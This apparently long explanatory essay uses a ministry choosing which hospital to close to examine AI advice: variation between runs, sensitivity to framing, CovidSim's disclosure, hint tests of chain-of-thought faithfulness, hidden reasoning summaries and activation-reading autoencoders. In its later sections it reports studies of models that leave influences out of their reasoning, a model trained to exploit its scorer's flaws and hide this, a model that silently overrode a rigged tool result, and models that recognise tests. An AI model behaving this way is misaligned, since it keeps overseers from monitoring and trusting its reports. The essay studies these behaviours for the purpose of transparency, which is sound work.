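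A language model can list three assumptions without having calculated anything from them, so the ministry should also run the prompt again with 30 minutes in place of 25. If the model still recommends Riverside, the listed assumptions did not determine its answer.

### Why one published answer is weak evidence

The official had seven answers, but the minister's memo reported only one. Some variation between runs is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt produces the same text.

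In practice it often doesn't, as the AI company Thinking Machines explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The main cause, according to a passage that Willison quotes, is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load. A different batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding makes the order affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting the enormous number gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.1. Such tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. According to msuiche's *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, the company sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and got 80 different replies. All 80 began with the same 102 tokens. Different texts may still contain the same recommendation.

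The wording of a prompt often affects a model's advice more than chance does. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They described the odds of each decision in two equivalent ways, such as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. In 32.4% of cases, the answer changed with the description. Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" to "no" when the prompt gave the odds of failure. The answer switched between yes and no in 0.6% of cases.

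To measure ordinary variation, the researchers rewrote some of the prompts in a conversational style and ran each three times on three of the models. Answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to prompts with opposite descriptions disagreed 34.3% of the time. An official who repeats one prompt and gets steady answers could therefore badly underestimate how much the advice depends on phrasing. Stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the disagreement between opposite descriptions to 6.7%, about the same as for repeats. Telling the model to look past the framing was less effective, leaving disagreement in 22.8% of cases.

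Financial advice shows a similar pattern. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) changed only one input, a household's answer to a question about its tolerance for risk. For households whose answer changed, the share of savings that the models recommended putting into stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 points when an identical prompt was repeated. Some of this change is justified, because advice should reflect a client's stated preferences. But one uncertain input can affect the advice far more than the model's randomness does.

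AI results are much steadier on some tasks. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) gave models four versions of the instructions for labelling emotions in text. Across the versions, the score of GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had a standard deviation of about one point out of 100. A small Qwen model, though, had a gap of 31 points between its best and worst versions on one test. Even when the overall score is steady, individual labels can change, and labelling a sentence is a narrower task than choosing a hospital to close.

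"Least harm to patients" is more like the rules in Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues' *DRIP-R* (2026). *DRIP-R* tested four models on 40 customer requests built around ambiguities in Amazon's returns policy, such as what counts as "unused". The models often gave different answers to the same request, and each model's repeated answers matched one another more often than they matched the other models' answers. Human annotators also disagreed about which outcomes were plausible. If the ministry runs one model many times, it may mistake that model's reading of an ambiguous question for the only reading.

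### Reporting a spread

A useful disclosure therefore reports how often each answer came up across several wordings, several runs of each wording and preferably several models. The number of runs matters because a small sample can show a clear majority by chance. With seven runs, a model that was evenly split between the two hospitals would recommend Riverside at least five times 23% of the time. If 71 of 100 runs favoured Riverside, the ministry could be fairly confident that the model's underlying rate of recommending it lay between about 61% and 79%.

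Publishing discarded runs also protects against an official who wants a particular answer. Suppose the model recommends Hillcrest in two out of seven runs on average. An official who wants Hillcrest has an 81% chance of getting it at least once in five attempts, and she can then publish that reply unedited.

Researchers who use language models to label texts before a statistical analysis face the same temptation. They have to choose a model, a prompt, a temperature and a way to turn replies into labels, and *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) shows that some reasonable-looking combinations lead to false conclusions. A researcher can search for one of these combinations deliberately or land on one by accident. The paper defines the risk as the probability of a false conclusion when someone picks at random among the reasonable combinations. To limit deliberate searching, the ministry could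 write down its prompts and number of runs before it sees any answers.

The ministry also has to repeat the whole process. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) had a model write advice and then convert it into numbers. When the researchers kept the text fixed and repeated only the conversion, the recommended stock shares typically varied about a quarter as much as when they repeated both steps, and the recommended consumption about a tenth as much. Most of the variation came from writing new advice. If the ministry kept one written analysis and reran only the final ranking, the results would look more consistent than they are.

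None of this measures accuracy, because a model that recommends Riverside in all 100 runs may be using the same wrong travel time in every one.

### CovidSim, an influential model opened to inspection

Epidemiologists had a similar argument about disclosure in 2020. CovidSim, a program from Imperial College London, simulates how an infection spreads among individuals who meet at home, school, university and work. Its users can simulate closing schools or isolating the sick and compare the predicted deaths. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial published results from the program in a paper known as Report 9. Report 9 predicted about 510,000 deaths in Britain if nobody did anything to slow the epidemic. It estimated that isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing people over 70 might halve the deaths to about 250,000, but that patients would still overwhelm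 intensive care.

Britain went into lockdown soon afterwards, and the University of Cambridge notes that many people have cited the model as one of the main reasons. Other groups also advised the government. In March the modelling committee SPI-M-O (2020) compared Imperial's assumptions with those of a team at Warwick. In Warwick's pessimistic scenario, contact at work fell to 75% of normal and contact at home rose to 125%. The committee judged Imperial's assumptions more pessimistic and adopted Imperial's outputs as the reasonable worst case for planning. It could compare the assumptions because both teams had written them down as numbers.

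The program itself was not public at first. Ferguson said the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) described this as defensible given how fast the team had to work, but called for the source code to be released so that others could replicate the results. It also credited the team with openly listing many assumptions, including that 30% of hospitalised patients would need critical care.

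The team later released a reworked version of the program, and in *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon supplied the files for regenerating the report's tables. Software engineers harshly criticized the code. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) quotes descriptions of it as "horrible" and "a buggy mess". But when Stephen Eglen of Cambridge ran it for Codecheck, a project that reruns the programs behind scientific papers, he reproduced the main findings, with most of his numbers within 5% of the published ones.

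Eglen's rerun showed that the program produced the reported numbers from the reported inputs. He did not review the epidemiology, so people still had to ask whether the inputs were right.

A team of computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań studied that question in 2021. CovidSim had 940 input parameters, though the COVID-19 simulations left many of them unused, such as those for vaccination. With advice from the Imperial group, the team selected 60 to explore and narrowed these to the 19 that mattered most. They gave each one a plausible range instead of a single value and ran the program about 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios. Three parameters accounted for roughly half the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. These were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay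 before sick people isolated.

In the stricter scenario, Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The average across the team's runs was roughly twice that, and a few runs reached five or six times Report 9's figure. Relative to its average, the output varied three times as much as the inputs in this scenario and twice as much in the looser one. In the looser scenario, the single published run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other plausible inputs the program reached that number in under 200 days.

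Even these ranges did not include the number of deaths Britain went on to record. The team had varied the 19 inputs but kept each scenario's R0 fixed, along with the number of intensive-care admissions that would trigger restrictions. R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* found that a higher starting R0 would have given a good forecast. A range can therefore be reported honestly and still be too narrow if nobody varied the assumption that was wrong. The Imperial group had not claimed that its inputs would match the coming months, and its main advice was that the country would need several measures at once.

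### A manifesto for modellers

*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, June 2020) sets out principles for people who build models and people who act on them. It uses the figure of 510,000 deaths as an example of false precision. Imperial's own analysis gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000 when it varied just one parameter.

Their remedy is to vary everything uncertain at the same time, including the structure of the model. The hospital example shows why, since correcting the traffic on one road changed the recommendation and correcting it on both changed it back. In one case they cite, three of the authors allowed for all the uncertainties together, and estimates of how much land farmers will irrigate in future varied more than fivefold.

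The manifesto also warns against complexity for its own sake. A model of the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada combined 286 smaller models with thousands of parameters, but the time water takes to seep down to the waste, which was crucial, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Similarly, a sixty-page annex on travel times wouldn't help if the ministry didn't know how many people would move into the new estate.

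Saltelli and colleagues argue that the choice of model is never neutral. Terms such as "cost–benefit" sound technical but presuppose a view of what matters, and so does the ministry's decision to count only serious cases. They want modellers to state such choices, involve the people affected and provide simplified versions of their models in plain language. They also want experts to admit ignorance, and praise the American epidemiologist Anthony Fauci for telling a politician that "there is no number-answer to your question". The language models in Zhang and colleagues' study could choose "uncertain", and the ministry's prompt should allow that answer too.

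All five principles apply to AI advice, but they work best when someone can list what the model assumes.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Anyone who doubted that 30% of hospitalised patients would need critical care could find that assumption in CovidSim, change it and rerun the program. A language model's parameters aren't labelled by what they mean, and no single parameter represents how much more a serious case matters than a minor one.

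*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows how much a model can leave unstated. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, with six runs for each model and country. On average, the models gave pensions about 15% of the budget, while European countries spend 40% to 45%, and gave housing about four times its real share. The prompt did not ask for either departure from actual spending. The researchers suggest that the models reflect public discussion, which covers the housing crisis more than pension commitments made decades ago.

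The gap doesn't prove that the models were wrong, since existing budgets may be wrong too. But a finance minister would want to know that the advice implied cutting pensions by more than half. The models justified every allocation in a sentence or two, and anyone reading one reply would have found a plausible reason for each figure. The researchers found the pattern by comparing the totals with real spending.

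Their results also show why a spread between runs can't replace a list of assumptions. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health spending ranged from 7% to 24%, which would warn any careful reader. Claude's share for Spanish pensions stayed between 24% and 26%, which looks reliable. Yet it was far below the real figure, even though Claude came closest of the four models.

Outsiders can infer some hidden assumptions by changing one input at a time. *Same Person, Different Advice* used this method to estimate that the models' recommended stock holdings vary with risk tolerance about two to three times as much as real households' holdings do, though it calls the comparison weak. Residents could similarly raise the number of minor cases at Riverside until the model's recommendation changed, to estimate how much weight the model gives those cases. But they can only test factors they think of. CovidSim's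 critics started from a list of 940 inputs, and nobody can give residents such a list for a language model.

A partial solution is to have the language model work with a conventional simulation whose assumptions are named. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) does this for an epidemic. Replacing permanent immunity with immunity that wanes after 180 days raised the predicted peak by 22.3% and added 15,240 predicted deaths. Switching from mostly mild to mostly severe cases raised the peak by only 8.1% but added 31,100 deaths. A government worried about hospital beds and one worried about deaths would need to check different assumptions first.

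The ministry could likewise ask its model to build the hospital comparison as a spreadsheet, then publish the spreadsheet and take the ranking from it. Residents could then change any number in it. They would still have to notice anything the model had left out, such as whether Northgate has enough beds for Riverside's patients.

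## Is the reasoning a model displays a true account of its answer?

The ministry could also publish the model's displayed reasoning, which might be that Riverside treats few serious cases and has good alternatives nearby. But if the official's prompt mentioned in passing that the minister favoured closing Riverside, the model might have picked Riverside because of that remark and then produced a plausible justification that played no part in its choice.

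Residents can check a model's justification without knowing how the model reached its answer. If the travel times are right and the conclusion follows, they have learned something about Riverside. But they need faithful reasoning, which reports what produced the answer, to tell whether the minister's wishes influenced the recommendation or whether correcting a wrong travel time would have changed it. A model that started from the answer may also have left out everything that favoured Riverside, so its argument can be one-sided even if every step is correct.

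Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to tell whether it shows how the model reached its answer. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge from the text alone whether chains of thought were faithful. On five sets of reasoning by a Qwen3 model, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful examples) ranged from 44% to 67%, while guessing would give 50%. A method that used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, did better.

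### The hint test

Researchers can instead plant an influence themselves and see whether the reasoning mentions it. With multiple-choice questions, the test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer moves to the hinted option.
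4. Count how many of those chains of thought report the hint's influence.

The faithfulness rate is then

faithfulness = (answers that moved to the hint, with reasoning that reports its influence) / (all answers that moved to the hint).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first without a hint and then with one. With the hint, 60 answers stay the same, 30 switch to the hinted option and 10 switch to some other option. The chain of thought mentions the hint's influence in 12 of the 30 cases where the model switched to the hinted option, so the faithfulness rate is 12/30, or 40%. The rate excludes the other 70 questions because their answers did not switch to the hinted option.

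Some answers may match the hinted option by chance, since identical prompts can produce different replies. If 3 of the 30 did, and the reasoning for those 3 correctly omitted the hint, then the hint influenced only 27 answers. The model would have reported that influence in 12 of 27 cases, or 44%.

The test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so the ministry could run it on the closure decision itself. If the model recommends Riverside, the official adds a sentence saying that the minister prefers Hillcrest. If the recommendation changes to Hillcrest and the reasoning discusses only ambulances, residents have good reason to doubt the model's account of the original answer too. However, the test covers only planted influences. Even if the reasoning mentions the minister every time, it may still omit a preference the model learned from its training data.

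### Results from twelve open-weight models

Researchers at Anthropic ran an influential version of this test in 2025. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of the relevant cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have replaced both, and two models were too few to show whether the problem was general.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia. The 498 questions came from two standard benchmarks, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs.

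One hint only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main faithfulness rates. The other five added text to the question:

- an expert professor's opinion (a "sycophancy" hint);
- a claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation ("consistency");
- a fake answer key in the question's formatting ("metadata");
- a statement of what the automatic grader expected ("grader");
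- an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission ("unethical").

These five hints moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs that included them. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint or only mentioned it.

By this standard, 69.7% of the chains of thought were faithful. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young concludes that training methods and model family matter more than size, although 12 models are too few to show which part of the training is responsible.

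DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 result. This is weak evidence of improvement because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model version may have changed.

The rate at which models acknowledged a hint varied widely with the type of hint. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer and 77.7% for the grader's expected answer, but only 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier choice. In their reasoning, the models were more likely to report an influence that looked like cheating than ordinary social pressure. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

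This pattern is a problem for public decisions. Officials rarely put stolen answers in their prompts, but they might well write that the chief medical adviser favours Riverside, or that the model recommended Riverside last month. The stolen-answer and grader hints made up 59% of Young's cases and raised the average faithfulness rate. When the hint was a professor's opinion or an earlier choice, only about half of the chains of thought were faithful across the two types combined.

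### What someone who reads only the answer would miss

Most people read only the final answer and whatever explanation comes with it. Young therefore searched the chains of thought and the answers separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Averaged across the models, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained such words, compared with about 28.6% of the answers.

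The gap between chains of thought and answers was largest for models with otherwise good scores. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in 99.3% of its chains of thought and 79.9% of its answers, so a wide gap isn't inevitable.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted a slightly larger set of 10,506 cases by where the hint appeared.

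| Where the text mentions the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who could read both the model's reasoning and its answer would find a mention of the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with 33% for someone who could read only the answer. If the official publishes the model's reply about Riverside and it doesn't mention the minister, residents learn very little about whether the minister's preference mattered.

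These figures are rougher than the judge's. The keyword lists in the second paper included ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning about science. The models also had to select exactly one answer, and a short reply may omit all its reasons, including the hint. An official who asks for a full explanation might get more. But the gap is too wide for stray keywords to explain much of it, and many busy users want short replies.

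Young suggests that the omission is a side effect of training that rewards only the final answer, so it need not be deliberate. Under such training, a model might learn to leave a suspicious-looking influence out of its reply but keep it in the chain of thought, where it helps the model work out the answer. The data don't test this hypothesis.

### The rate depends on who does the counting

Someone has to judge whether a chain of thought reports the hint's influence. Suppose a model writes that the professor chose C and that it will check for itself, then works through the question and arrives at C. The text mentions the professor but presents C as the model's own conclusion.

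Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods of measuring faithfulness to the same 10,276 cases. A search for 38 telltale phrase patterns classed 74.4% of the chains of thought as faithful. Having three language models vote on the cases the search had missed raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, classed 69.7% as faithful. The highest and lowest results differ by 12.9 percentage points, although the models' behaviour was identical.

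| Hint | Cases | Faithful according to phrase search and panel | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's earlier choice | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Fake answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Most of the disagreement over the professor was about whether mentioning the professor is enough for the reasoning to count as faithful. In 883 of these cases, the phrase search and panel classified the reasoning as faithful and Claude did not; the reverse happened twice. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the search and panel but seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third.

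Young did not have people label a sample of the cases, so we can't tell from the data which method is the most accurate. The right standard also depends on what the reader wants to know. A mention is enough for a resident checking whether the minister's preference was in the prompt, but finding out whether the ambulance argument produced the recommendation requires the stricter standard. A company that advertises a faithfulness rate should therefore say how it measured that rate.

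*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reported a much lower figure in January. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned a planted hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials. The ratio is different because Mehta counted every trial, including those where the hint had no effect. In the worked example, suppose the reasoning also mentioned the hint in 8 of the 70 cases that Young's measure excludes. The same model would then score 20% by Mehta's count (20 of 100 trials) and 40% by Young's. A low score on Mehta's measure partly reflects trials in which the model ignored a bad hint and so had less reason to mention it.

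Mehta also tried to get the models to report hints more often. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report any they found raised the reporting rate to 100%, but they then reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. The instruction also cut their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made them 23.7 points more likely to follow a bad hint. If the ministry added such an instruction to its prompt, residents would get a list of influences but couldn't tell which were real.

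When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this to mean they had noticed the hint and chosen not to report it. But the question itself implied that there was a hint, and a model that can look back at the prompt can find one it had not used before.

### Reasoning can be informative without being fully faithful

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Young's results support this, since the chains of thought contained much that the answers left out. Reasoning that omits the minister's preference may still show residents that the model used a driving time of 25 minutes, or that it never factored in whether Northgate has enough beds, and they can act on either.

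The case for relying on displayed reasoning is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing out the steps. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is C" without mentioning it, because following it requires no work. But comparing three hospitals by case numbers and travel times may take calculations that the model can complete only by writing down intermediate results, much as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers. If the answer depends on those results, a reader of the full chain of thought can see them. Tests with simple hints may therefore make chains of thought look less useful than they are for hard problems.

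Researchers can test whether a particular task requires written steps. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including medical questions and school mathematics. With OpenAI's o4-mini, deleting a sentence changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of the tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was 15% or less on all six.

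Results from Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 complicate the argument that a model's written reasoning is a true account of its answer if the model needs that reasoning to reach it. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could write out its reasoning, so it needed the text. Yet deleting any single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that such reasoning helps the model reach the answer but that its steps are interchangeable, so users can trust the answers more than the explanations.

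The deletion test may be too harsh, because it can't easily distinguish a step that didn't matter from a step that appears twice. If one line of a calculation gives the effect of closing Riverside as 60,000 added patient-minutes and a later line repeats the figure, deleting the first line removes nothing the model needs.

The type of question also mattered. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial film reviews, some with one clear signal and some with conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Deleting a sentence from Claude Opus's reasoning changed its verdict 3% of the time on the simple reviews and 35% on the conflicting ones, though most deletions left the verdict unchanged in both cases. Deciding whether to close a hospital involves many conflicting considerations, so the model's written reasoning may matter more there than on easy questions.

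When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but the share that affected the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

The ministry should therefore treat a chain of thought as a source of leads. An error or improper influence that appears in the text is worth investigating, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that there was none, especially for influences a model can follow without writing out any steps.

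### Why users get a summary

All of this assumes that someone can read the chain of thought. For most of the leading commercial models, only the developer can.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a Social Science Research Council post, describes why OpenAI hid the reasoning text of its o1 models when it introduced them. OpenAI feared that competitors would train their own models on the text, a method called distillation, which it has accused DeepSeek of using. It still lists "safeguards against distillation" among its reasons for restricting how customers reuse even encrypted reasoning. Another reason for hiding the text was that, unedited, it can contain unsafe material, such as dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer.

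OpenAI also worried that showing customers every chain of thought would give a company an incentive to train its model to write more presentable ones. The model might then learn to leave objectionable thoughts out of the text while still acting on them, which would make the text less useful for detecting bad behaviour. On this view, hiding the original chain of thought helps keep it an accurate record of the model's reasoning.

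If this is right, only the company can read the most truthful account of the model's reasoning, which widens the gap in knowledge between developers and everyone else. The strength of the effect is also unclear. DeepSeek publishes its models' chains of thought, yet DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest faithfulness rate of the 12 models Young tested. But that is only one model, and professors' opinions are not the kind of embarrassing content a company would most want to remove.

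The other reasons also have some merit. A ministry has no need to help its supplier's competitors, and a chain of thought about hospital security might contain details that nobody should publish. But neither reason justifies withholding the text from an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential.

### What developers show in late 2026

Most large developers now follow the same pattern. xAI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page updated on 23 November 2026, says that Grok 4.7 customers can read a summary of the reasoning but receive the reasoning itself only in encrypted form. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes the main exception, a setting that returns the chain of thought with the answer.

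| Developer and models | What a customer can read | The original chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, recent Claude models | A summary, on request | Encrypted |
| OpenAI, hosted models such as GPT-6.2 Astra | A summary, on request | Withheld or encrypted |
| Google, Gemini | A summary, on request, which may be empty | Encrypted |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | A summary | Encrypted |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | The chain of thought | Readable |
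| OpenAI, open-weight gpt-oss | The chain of thought | Readable |

The encrypted copies let a model continue its work in a later exchange. When a customer sends one back to Anthropic, the company's server decrypts it and restores the original reasoning for the model. The ministry could therefore keep the full reasoning behind the Riverside recommendation in its own files but be unable to read it.

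The ministry also pays for the original text, because both Anthropic and OpenAI charge for every token of it. The official can see its length in the usage figures. If the model produced 20,000 tokens and the summary has 300, she knows that the summary leaves out a great deal, but she can't tell whether any of it mattered.

OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before it can use reasoning summaries with the latest models. Several recent Claude models may refuse a request to set out their internal reasoning in the reply. In June 2025, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* praised Anthropic for showing the full chain of thought, but the company no longer does so.

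### Why outsiders can't check the summary

Even a perfect summary of an unfaithful chain of thought would mislead readers, and the summary can add errors. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve "the key ideas", but customers can't check this because they have only the summary, not the original chain of thought.

Suppose outsiders run the hint test on a commercial model and find that its summaries report the hint in 56% of the cases where the answer moved. Let *f* be the share of cases in which the chain of thought reports the hint, and *k* the share of those reports that survive in the summary. If summaries never invent a report, then

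*f* × *k* = 0.56.

The chain of thought might report the hint 70% of the time and the summary might keep 80% of those reports, or the two figures might be swapped. The summary might also keep every report, with the chain of thought reporting the hint only 56% of the time. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, so they don't know whether the developer should fix the model or the summariser. They know even less if summaries sometimes add reasons that the chain of thought didn't contain.

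Researchers can summarise an open-weight model's chains of thought themselves and compare the summaries with the originals. This would show how much a typical summary loses, but not how much Anthropic's or OpenAI's summaries lose, because those companies use their own summarisers.

Outsiders can still measure how often the displayed text reports a known influence, which is the result that matters most to residents. They need only the prompt, access to the same model and enough runs. A ministry that also wants residents to see the original reasoning can use an open-weight model and publish the full chain of thought. That model would probably be some months behind the best, and residents would still need the hint test to judge how far to trust the text.

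## Can looking inside a model give people real understanding?

If the model picked Riverside because of an influence that its chain of thought left out, and nobody had thought to include that influence in a hint test, residents could read the whole chain of thought without discovering it. But the influence must have passed through the model's activations, so researchers have been trying to read those.

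Newer models also do more work without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Translating activations into text

At each layer of a language model, every token of the input has its own activation, a list of thousands of numbers. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a way to turn one such list into English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The second, the reconstructor,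 receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original numbers.

Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error

*L* = E[ ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² ],

where *h* is the original activation, *z* is the verbalizer's description of it and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. The double bars and the square mean that you subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add up the squares. E stands for the average over many activations and descriptions.

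Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor returned 0.8 and 0.6. The error would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. To put errors on a common scale, the researchers compare them with the error from always guessing the average activation, whatever the description. If that average were (0, 0), the error from guessing it would be 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If 0.08 were a typical error, the descriptions would then explain 92% of the variance. The autoencoders that Anthropic trained for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

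The formula doesn't require the description to be readable or true. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped, and first trained both copies on these descriptions. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial style. So the text is readable largely because of the initial training on Opus 4.5's descriptions, and it may carry over that model's guesses about a model's internal states.

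### What the descriptions have revealed

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the most obvious Russian cue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with a reply left in the original language, and then found such examples.

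In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a software tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and results from a separate method that traces how internal features affect the output supported this. Although the model was right this time, a ministry that told a model to take its hospital ranking from a spreadsheet would want to know if the model had ignored the spreadsheet.

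The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identified something that affects behaviour. While Opus 4.6 was composing a couplet, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The poem changed as intended about half the time.

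Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, describes a harder trial. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The resulting habits included putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in under 3% of attempts, even when it had other tools for inspecting the model. With the autoencoder, it succeeded in 12% to 15%, a large improvement that still left most attempts unsuccessful.

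The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. This supports Rost's warning about models that detect when they are being tested. Rewriting test prompts to look like ordinary requests usually lowered the figure, as expected if the model was recognising tests. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the figure could also fall if the activations encoded only that a prompt looked artificial.

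### A false description can still rebuild the activation

Šekrst and Geld object mainly to the reconstruction score. They imagine a description that makes two claims, first that an internal state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, someone could replace the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the new words shifted the rebuilt numbers, regardless of which claim was true.

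For Riverside, the description might read "hospital closure, minister favours Riverside, model discounting her view". The first two phrases could be enough to rebuild the activation, so the third, which residents would care about most, could be false without affecting the score.

Anthropic's researchers partly tested this by deleting single claims about the input text and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to verify any single claim. Deleting false claims related to the text's subject also hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth.

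*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor in one publicly released autoencoder could tell which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. It chose the correct description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description that differed in one false claim, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With just 35 such pairs, that result is about one and a half standard errors above chance. The reconstructor also had an advantage over any human reader, because it could compare each description with the real activation. The false claims were about the conversation, which a reader could have checked anyway.

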